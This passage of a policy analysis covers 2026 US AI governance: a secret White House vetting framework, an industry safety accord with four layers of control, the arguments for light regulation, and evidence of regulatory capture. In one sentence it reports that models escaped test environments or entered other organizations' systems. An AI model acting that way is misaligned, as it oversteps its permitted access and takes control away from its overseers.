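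According to leaked details reported by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. That would spare small developers a review they could not easily afford, but nobody can recall an open model if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry American officials most. These risks don't apply to the procedure. The government could publish the rules for choosing partners, the deadlines for its decisions and the names of the officials who make them without helping any hacker. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that NIST write public criteria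 for trusted partners, based on the work they do.

Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reviewed what outsiders did not know about it. There was no sign of publication by early December.

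### The White House accord

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models had got out of test environments or into other organizations' computer systems. Trump responded with an agreement among companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six executives signed on 29 September. Its name uses the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

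As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
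2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Banks have long used similar layers of checks, which can work well when the auditor is free to report bad news and someone with power hears it. The 2023 commitments promised outside testing of models. The accord adds outside checks on the company's safety procedures and makes directors responsible for the results. It is also broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical dangers and models that misbehave on their own.

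However, the reports go to each company's board, not to the government. An auditor can find a serious fault without the public hearing about it. Nothing in Mascellino's account suggests a common standard for passing an audit, so two companies could both claim to comply while accepting very different risks.

The accord creates no regulatory requirement and no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding". Some violations might still break other laws. The Federal Trade Commission could argue that a company deceived customers by advertising audits that never took place. California could fine a large developer that copied the promises into its SB 53 framework and then ignored them, although SB 53 is the kind of state law the administration wants Congress to override.

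The people at the signing disagreed about what it meant. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but sets no date or condition for doing so.

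### Licensing or self-regulation

Under an ordinary licensing system, the law forbids an activity until an official permits it. Applicants can read the criteria in advance and appeal a refusal. The United States has no such system for AI models. Another Just Security article pointed out that mandatory licensing would need a statute, that the June order cites no such statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without one.

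Even so, critics with different politics think that one exists in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning research group, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary program would become involuntary, and thought the Anthropic and OpenAI cases proved this right. The paper mainly complains that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

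The liberal Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in an article by Conner. It conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it warned that without limits on such a power, a president could secretly let only one political party's committee use a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's went on sale.

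The White House can reasonably reply that Section 3(c) disclaims licensing, that the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and that OpenAI launched its model within two weeks. Almost all the evidence for a licensing system comes from June and early July, when officials were reacting to abilities they had not seen before and had no procedure for handling. The framework may have made their decisions more regular since then, but nobody outside the process can check while it stays secret.

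Most safety work at these companies is self-regulated. They decide how to test for biological risks, how closely to monitor their models and whether an audit result should delay a launch. Releasing a model with strong hacking abilities is an exception, because the government has shown that it can remove such a product from the market in an evening, and developers have to plan for that.

This power is closer to an informal veto than to a license. A license sets out what a company must do and protects it once it has complied. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before launch and still lost the model, with no hearing beforehand. Companies would also find a similar letter hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, though they could still bring constitutional claims. The veto also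 gives the public little protection, since it depends on officials noticing a danger and choosing to act, and they need not treat companies consistently.

Anthropic and the Center for American Progress want Congress to replace this arrangement with a statute. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The center would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the restriction. The center described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Until Congress acts, the Commerce Department can send any developer a letter like the one of 12 June.

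## The case for light regulation

Trump and his advisers defend light regulation, with few binding duties specific to AI, though the sudden restrictions of June 2026 fit poorly with that policy. Supporters of light regulation make five main arguments, about China, timing, existing law, differing state rules and delayed benefits. A person can accept one argument and reject the others, and some companies that make these arguments also want certain binding rules.

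### Staying ahead of China

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain the most economically and militarily. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told senators in September 2025 that America had a comfortable lead in 2020 but that the gap had narrowed significantly by 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee hearing transcript, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). In June 2026 David Sacks, previously Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and warned that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

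The argument depends on four premises: the US lead matters a great deal, it is small, safety rules would shrink it, and China would not slow down in return. Senator Ted Cruz defended the first premise at the same hearing, saying that the leading nation's values would shape how the world uses AI and that a Chinese victory could mean an order built on "surveillance and coercion".

Kratsios was more concerned about customers. During Trump's first term he had urged foreign governments not to buy telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but the United States had trouble offering an alternative. He thought the United States could now offer the best chips, models and applications, and that no country's technology had yet become the world standard. Once developers in a country have built their software on Chinese models and chips, they may not switch. If he is right, a short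 delay could keep American companies out of a market for many years.

The weakest premise is that safety rules would shrink the lead by much. The June 2026 order allows at most 30 days of early access, which is between a ninth and a sixth of the lead Sacks described. The lead would shrink by less than that because the developer can train its next model in the meantime. Publishing a safety plan takes even less time. Safety rules that guard against theft of a model's weights would protect the lead, since a rival that steals them catches up at once. The administration has also licensed hundreds of thousands of powerful chips for sale to China, which seems more likely to help Chinese developers than a reporting requirement for American ones.

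Supporters can answer that delays add up. A 30-day review could easily become a 90-day one, because an official who approves a dangerous model will be blamed, while nobody notices a model that arrives late. This is a good reason to worry about licensing, but a weaker reason to oppose rules that only require companies to disclose their findings.

The fourth premise may be partly self-fulfilling, because if each government assumes that the other will never accept limits, neither has much reason to propose any. In September 2026 the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump made clear that he wanted little more, saying "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

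### Rules written too early

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025)). Lawmakers do not yet know which uses of AI will do serious harm, so they are likely to regulate the wrong ones. Their mistakes would also last, because agencies, lawyers and companies organize their work around a rule once it exists. Biden's reporting order illustrates the difficulty. Its computation threshold looked crude less than three years later, when Trump's June order relied on a direct test of abilities.

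*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, praised Vance for choosing "permissionless innovation" over precaution. This approach lets people try new things by default, and the government responds to harms as they appear. The paper blamed layers of precautionary rules for Europe's weakness in digital technology.

Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI. Joshua Gans found that if society learns about AI's harms mainly by using it, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can reverse a bad decision. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman were more cautious, concluding from a model in which the technology might do large and lasting damage that adoption should be gradual. Much of the disagreement is about whether decisions can be reversed, as they can when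 an employer stops using a biased hiring tool but not when a virus has been released or a model downloaded.

Kratsios cited drones as a practical example. In Trump's first term, the government set up a pilot program that let companies fly drones in ways the rules did not normally allow. The Federal Aviation Administration used data from the program to write new rules on flying beyond the operator's sight. Cruz's Sandbox Act would apply this method to AI. A company could ask for a two-year waiver from a federal rule that obstructs its product, and would have to agree in writing to limit risks to health and consumers.

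In the drone program, however, regulators already controlled the airspace, decided who could take part and received the data, so the program does not support having no rules. Frontier AI developers have no comparable regulator to grant a waiver. An agency can learn from experience only if someone reports it, and Trump's first act on AI revoked the reporting requirement.

Officials can reply that CAISI kept learning about models through voluntary agreements, which is a good answer as long as companies cooperate. Deciding how to respond to an alarming result was harder, because the government had no settled procedure for that when Anthropic announced Mythos.

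### Existing law already covers most harm

Cruz summed up this argument at the hearing: "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." A scammer who clones someone's voice commits fraud, and an employer who uses software to reject applicants because of their race still violates civil rights law. Judges are already applying negligence, contract, consumer protection and copyright law to AI. On this view, legislatures should look for a real gap in existing law before writing a new statute, and should target harmful conduct regardless of the tool used.

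The June 2026 order applied this reasoning to hacking by prioritizing enforcement of existing criminal laws. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that this includes enforcement against people who use AI agents to unlawfully access data for a crime.

Critics object that courts act after the harm, which matters much more for an attack on a power grid than for a misleading advertisement. Defenders answer that liability also encourages companies to prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to avoid it and usually knows more than a regulator about how to do so. A general duty of reasonable care also adapts to new dangers without an act of Congress.

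The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. It also costs less to run, because courts act only when someone has suffered harm. But it is less effective when a company could not pay for all the damage or would probably escape a lawsuit.

Frontier AI has features of both kinds. Developers know their models far better than any agency does, but the worst harms could exceed what even a rich company can pay. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, for an expected harm of $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so liability gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have. A developer could also plausibly escape a lawsuit, since victims may never learn which model a hacker used or be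 able to prove that better safeguards would have stopped the attack.

Existing law therefore deals well with common harms but poorly with rare catastrophes, which are the subject of California's SB 53. It also becomes less reliable if the government narrows liability. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. The request has reasonable grounds, because a developer cannot foresee every crime, but officials who rely on lawsuits to deter careless developers weaken that deterrent if they block many of the lawsuits. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted both "robust legal liability" and regulation.

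### Fifty sets of state rules

AI companies sell the same model in every state, and few could build a separate version for each. Kratsios therefore told the senators that a "patchwork" of state rules makes it extraordinarily hard to offer new products nationally. He added that differing rules give more power to large companies with "armies of lawyers". Supporters of light regulation make the same argument about safety rules generally.

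The argument also has a democratic version. If a company can sell only one version of its model, it will build that version to satisfy the strictest large state. California legislators then in effect write rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out. Congress represents both states, so it is the natural place to decide how companies may develop a product that people in every state use.

The burden on developers depends on whether the state laws conflict. A developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents will usually meet California's too, and both states reserve most duties for large developers. The burden from frontier safety laws is modest so far, but it could grow. Supporters of light regulation can point out that legislators in other states keep proposing laws and that courts may interpret even identical wording differently.

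It is less clear why differences between state rules are a reason for light regulation, since a single strict federal law would remove the patchwork as completely as a moratorium would. Senator Marsha Blackburn said at the hearing that states had stepped in because Congress had "proven incapable" of protecting creative work.

Gary Peters, a Democratic senator from Michigan, asked who would decide which state laws were "prudent" enough to be exempt from the Action Plan's limits on funding. Kratsios said the heads of the agencies awarding the money would decide. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose funds over its laws against AI-generated sexual exploitation and political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings). Kratsios replied that he had no control over agencies' budgets. If agencies can judge the same state law differently, companies gain little legal certainty.

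### The cost of delay

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said the new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation kept innovators from taking risks. The Action Plan promises new materials, new drugs and new ways to produce energy. Senator Ted Budd, who chaired the hearing, hoped AI would raise growth enough to bring the national debt under control. Kratsios expected small farms to get precision tools that previously only large farms could afford.

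If even some of these benefits are real, delaying them does harm. The harm is hard to see because nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them, have long made this point. Their argument helps explain why Sacks uses "an FDA for AI" as a warning. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in 2023 and wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths and that preventing it from saving lives was a form of murder.

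Whether a rule is worth the delay it causes depends on the value of the lost time and the harm the rule prevents. To use invented figures, if AI added $1 trillion a year to the economy, delaying all of it by one month would cost about $83 billion. A rule that cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion. Small changes in these guesses can reverse the result, so judging a rule requires some estimate of the danger as well as the cost of delay.

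A review of one frontier model would also delay only a small part of the benefits. Doctors, farmers and chemists could keep using every model already on sale. The Action Plan itself describes slow adoption by large organizations as the main bottleneck, and attributes it partly to "distrust" and a "lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital might buy AI sooner if it could rely on an independent test.

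Supporters have two good replies. First, the same passage also lists a "complex regulatory landscape" as a cause, so badly designed rules could slow hospitals further. Second, frontier models become cheap tools a year later, so delaying them may later delay the tools ordinary users get. These replies make a better case against heavy rules on using AI in medicine or farming than against testing a few of the most powerful models.

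### Where supporters disagree

Venture investors are generally the most hostile to new rules. Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047 and has argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build it. This position relies heavily on the arguments about existing law and early regulation. It suits a firm that invests in many young companies, most of which cannot predict what their products will do.

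The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that mostly buy AI. Richards (2025), writing for the chamber, welcomed Vance's move away from treating AI as "inherently" a safety issue.

The large developers mostly want one national standard. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and argued that burdensome state laws would help China. Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws. It said developers often cannot see how customers use their models, so the businesses deploying a model are usually better placed to manage the risks. This is often true of a hiring tool, but the argument is less convincing for hacking ability, which the developer creates and can measure before anyone else has the model.

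These companies accept some duties, at least in principle. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that after the June 2026 order, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions" with technical advice and broad public input. The companies also say they have their own reasons to be careful. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord, and Sam Altman said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". That restraint is evidence for self-regulation, but it is easier to sustain when a company believes its rivals will do the same, which is one of the main reasons to write a common rule.

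Anthropic shares several of these premises but draws a different conclusion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and has pressed for tighter limits on selling chips to China. But he opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws, and the company endorsed SB 53 that September. In 2026 it supported giving the government a fair and transparent process for blocking unsafe releases. Someone can believe that the race with China matters and that delay does harm, and still want binding safety rules for the few companies building the most advanced AI.

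### How the administration explained the reviews of 2026

In May 2026, Trump put off signing the order on frontier models, saying he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead. Sacks had urged him to reconsider the draft, according to a Politico report cited by the law firm King & Spalding. Trump signed a revised order in June, and the White House had to explain how it could oppose safety rules and also examine new models.

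The White House mainly defended the program as voluntary and narrow. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on the day of the signing, adding that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Companies would share models with strong hacking abilities so that the government and operators of critical infrastructure could prepare their defenses. Lennett recalled that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an FDA for AI. In NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks responded by citing the order's clause on licensing, which he read as an express ban. In the order's opening section, published by the Federal Register, Trump attributed America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation".

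The administration could also claim some continuity, since the Action Plan had called for testing frontier models for national security risks a year earlier. The plan's rationale fits the argument about China. American models are ahead, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The government tests American models partly to learn how to defend against Chinese ones.

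*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research center CSIS, concluded that the administration was still reluctant to regulate, and NYU Stern rejected the common view that Trump had reversed himself. Senator Mark Warner supported the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* had made a similar criticism in May, recalling that Sacks once attributed warnings about AI to a "doomer industrial complex". Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

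Both readings are partly true. The order is consistent with light regulation because it imposes no duty on developers. But officials had changed their minds about the facts. Before Mythos they treated dangerous abilities as a speculative worry, and afterward as an urgent one.

Trump gave much the same explanation for the September accord, promising on the day he signed it that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much after that summer's hacking incidents.

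The order of 12 June restricting Anthropic's models is much harder to reconcile with these arguments. The Commerce Department used existing law, as Cruz recommended, but it acted before any proven harm, without a published standard and on less than two hours' notice. Kratsios had told the Senate that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty". When Trump signed the June order, Londono of the Cato Institute warned that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Someone who wants limited government may have reason to prefer a short statute with clear criteria to a voluntary system backed by a power that officials can use without warning.

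## The argument that the industry has captured AI policy

Many critics of light regulation think officials favor it because AI companies have persuaded, funded or employed them. This claim of regulatory capture is hard to prove, because officials who sincerely believed in light regulation would adopt many of the same policies as captured ones.

### What capture means

The modern theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. This contradicted the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He thought industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and price controls. One of his examples was the railroads, which faced new competition from trucks in the 1930s. Texas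 and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on competitors over government cash, because new firms would soon arrive to share the cash. People who fear that AI safety rules would protect big companies rely on this version of the theory. Critics of Trump's policy instead charge that companies used their influence to get rid of rules. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture, which makes regulation weaker or cheaper for firms than the law intended or the public interest requires. They mention federal preemption as one method. For example, in the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they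 supervised.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) gives a broad and a narrow definition of capture. In the broad one, special interests affect any kind of state intervention, which would cover nearly every successful lobbying campaign. In the narrow one, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that supervise them. That would exclude most AI policy, because no federal agency supervises AI developers in general and no AI developer is a monopoly. Carpenter and Moss offer a definition that is more useful for AI. It requires that policy move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intentionally act to cause this.

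Carpenter and Moss also set out what someone must show to prove capture. The accuser needs an account of the public interest that others could test and reject, and evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The accuser must also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which the victim had argued bitterly with his son a few days earlier, which would make the son a suspect but would not be enough to convict him.

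Capture can also be partial. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from some undue influence but still does more good than harm. They think it is much rarer for capture to make a regulation worse than no regulation at all.

Capture differs from ordinary lobbying, corruption and honest agreement, though it is easily confused with them. A company lobbies when it asks officials for something, and officials often need to listen because the company knows the technology best. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and speak of capture only when it leads to policies that put private interests unjustly ahead of public ones. Corruption means an official trades a decision for personal gain, which is usually a crime. Capture can happen without a crime, and one bribe for one contract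 would not amount to capture.

Capture is hardest to distinguish from honest agreement. An official may have opposed AI regulation for years before meeting anyone from the industry. But companies can help people who already agree with them gain influence. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies do this with academics, supporting those whose sincere beliefs suit them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. If companies do the same with officials, the industry can change policy even when the officials are sincere.

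### Four premises

The critics' argument needs four premises, and different evidence would refute each.

1. **Companies have privileged access to officials.** This would be false if independent scientists, consumer groups and safety advocates saw officials as often as companies did and had the same chance to comment on drafts.
2. **Policy has moved toward what the companies want.** This would be false if the companies had asked for something else, or if the policy was already in place when they asked.
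3. **The companies' influence caused the move.** This would be false if officials would have done the same anyway, because of their own beliefs, their promises to voters or their worries about China.
4. **The public is worse off.** This would be false if the abandoned rules would have cost the public more than the harm they prevented.

Plenty of evidence shows that the companies have access to the government. In August 2026, for example, White House staff took the companies through the framework for reviewing frontier models, which the public could not read. Policy has also moved toward several of the companies' wishes, such as preemption of state laws. But any government that admired the industry would probably give it access and favorable policy, so this evidence does little to establish the other two premises.

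The fourth premise depends on what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) points out that the standard definition of capture assumes an answer and also requires a guess about what policy would otherwise have been. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals, including harm prevention, innovation, privacy and competitiveness. Someone who thinks state AI laws do more harm than good will think that lobbying against them serves the public interest.

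### Money, information and a shared outlook

Companies can influence officials with money because they have more at stake in a particular rule than any voter does. Suppose a rule would cost one developer $50 million and be worth 50 cents to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $170 million, but no individual would have much reason to write to Congress over 50 cents, while the developer would have good reason to spend millions fighting the rule. Donations can also work as a warning. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

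A second channel is information that only the companies have. Officials need to know what a model can do to write a sensible rule about it, and much of that knowledge stays inside the company. Several of the experts said companies withheld important details, such as what data they trained on. The former staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know far more than anyone in Congress. Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting duty probably strengthened this channel, because the government now relies on companies to share their test results voluntarily.

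Public comments on proposed rules are one of the few places where researchers can see the information companies supply to agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. They used language models to extract every source cited and checked samples by hand. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture policy through comments alone, for example by flooding agencies with technical material.

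This is good evidence about comments, but it does not cover private meetings. It also cannot measure the companies' main advantage, which is unpublished knowledge that nobody can cite. A company with good access may not need to put much effort into a public comment.

The third channel is a shared outlook. Officials who spend much of their time with technology executives may come to share their assumptions, such as the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites. They may also defer to people they admire. An employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) studied this kind of influence in trade agreements through ethnographic research on their digital commerce rules.

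Outlooks are hard to trace to a source. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It looks for ideas about AI that many speakers shared and examines whose power those ideas supported. This method can find common assumptions, but senators could have got them from executives, newspapers or their own experience. The belief that America must beat China in AI serves the companies' interests, but many officials who worry about Chinese military power would hold it without the companies' influence. Carpenter and Moss accept that firms can capture policy through culture, but they require the same proof as for any other kind of capture, namely that firms set out to shape opinion for their own benefit and that the public lost by it.

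### Movement of staff and personal investments

People also move between companies and government, which critics call the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job at a company may avoid offending it. A former official can sell contacts and knowledge of how decisions get made, and a former executive may bring the industry's assumptions into government. But few people understand frontier AI, and most of them have worked for companies that build it or invest in it. A government that refused to hire them would know less about the technology it was regulating.

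Several of Trump's main AI officials came from the industry. Michael Kratsios was a managing director of Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, before he became director of the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI. David Sacks, Trump's first chief adviser on AI, runs a venture capital firm and kept some of his investments while he worked on policy.

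Federal law generally bars executive branch employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive this rule if it judges an interest too small to affect the employee's integrity. Sacks sold many of his holdings, and White House waivers in 2025 let him keep others while working on crypto and AI. That November, The New York Times counted 449 stakes he still held in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that the claim of a conflict was false, that he had followed the ethics rules, and that government service had cost him money.

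In its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy "to the benefit of industry". He has defended the industry's position. In September 2026 he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and said developers were responsible for making the technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

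Sacks had a financial interest in the policies he worked on, and a waiver made it legal for him to do that work while keeping the interest. But this does not show that he would have given different advice without the investments. Many wealthy technology investors opposed AI regulation in those years, whether or not they had government jobs. His interests also differ from those of the largest developers, since venture capital firms mostly own shares in younger companies.

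Trump has a similar conflict. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the Trump family's businesses have become "increasingly intertwined" with the AI boom. According to the Post, Trump has kept trading stocks in office and, unlike his recent predecessors, has not put his assets in a blind trust. The law that required waivers for Sacks does not apply to presidents. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Martínez (2026) in *Former ethics lawyer says Trump's crypto poses 'clear conflict of interest'* that such conflicts would be a violation for any other executive branch official. Painter was discussing Trump's crypto earnings, but the same exemption covers AI stocks. The White House said in 2025 that Trump's children managed his assets in a trust and that there was no conflict of interest.

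Other people have moved from government to the companies. Dean Ball, who wrote the AI Action Plan, left the White House in August 2025 and became OpenAI's head of strategic futures in July 2026. The move looks like a reward because the plan favored the industry in many ways. However, more than a year before he took the job, Ball had argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) against giving a central government agency the power to regulate AI, partly because companies might capture such an agency, a process that he wrote "need not be a corrupt one".

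Shortly before Ball started at OpenAI, the government pressed the company to limit the launch of its newest model. Ball called the administration's worries about AI "100 percent legitimate" but said officials were probably overreacting, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Only the remark about overreacting suited OpenAI.

Democrats and their staff have made similar moves. Elizabeth Kelly ran the AI Safety Institute under Biden when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic, and joined Anthropic in 2025. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Wei and colleagues noted that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. None of this shows that anyone made a decision to please a future employer, but it does suggest that officials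 would keep moving to AI companies if the White House changed parties.

### What the experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues tried to find out which of these channels matter most. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each expert saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which ones mattered in AI.

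Experts most often named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as private meetings and dinners, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Only four considered donations and gifts important at that time. The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Some did not see it as a major problem yet but expected it to grow once the government had rules to interpret and enforce.

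The experts worried mostly about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one thought the idea made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway. Most of the experts did not think the companies had already captured US policy. Wei and colleagues warned that it can be premature to call a policy captured while people are still debating it.

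Interviews are a sensible way to study influence that happens in private, and these identified plausible channels, but they cannot show how much each channel changed policy. Because the experts worked from a list, the counts may partly reflect what was on it. The experts also spoke while Biden's reporting requirement was in force and before Congress debated a moratorium on state laws, so their judgment that there was no capture does not apply to Trump's second term. The low ranking of donations may be out of date too, since Elon Musk alone spent about $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign.

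### What the news reports contained

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, retaliation against whistleblowers and sponsorship of research, then looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles on AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, from three periods around international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025.

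Two members of the team read each article separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing law, including privacy and copyright law. About half the articles also contained an argument that the team thought companies or officials used to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation. Ten instances involved people moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States.

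The team concluded that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency, but the data do not support such a strong conclusion. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of those from Reuters, so the choice of articles greatly affected the results.

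A bigger problem is that the definitions can cover things other than capture. One of the 27 mechanisms is when a government adopts the industry's way of describing an issue, so an official who independently concluded that regulation slows innovation could count as evidence of capture. Another is breaking existing law, which does not necessarily change policy in the industry's favor. A company that violates copyright may face a stricter law as a result.

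Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms they list affected regulation. Their list is still useful because it shows investigators what to look for, such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee. But counting reports of these mechanisms or interviewing experts cannot show what policy would have been without the industry's influence. That requires evidence about particular decisions, such as successive drafts, meeting records, and testimony from people who were present.

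### The AI Now Institute's account

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how the industry's position changed. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain.

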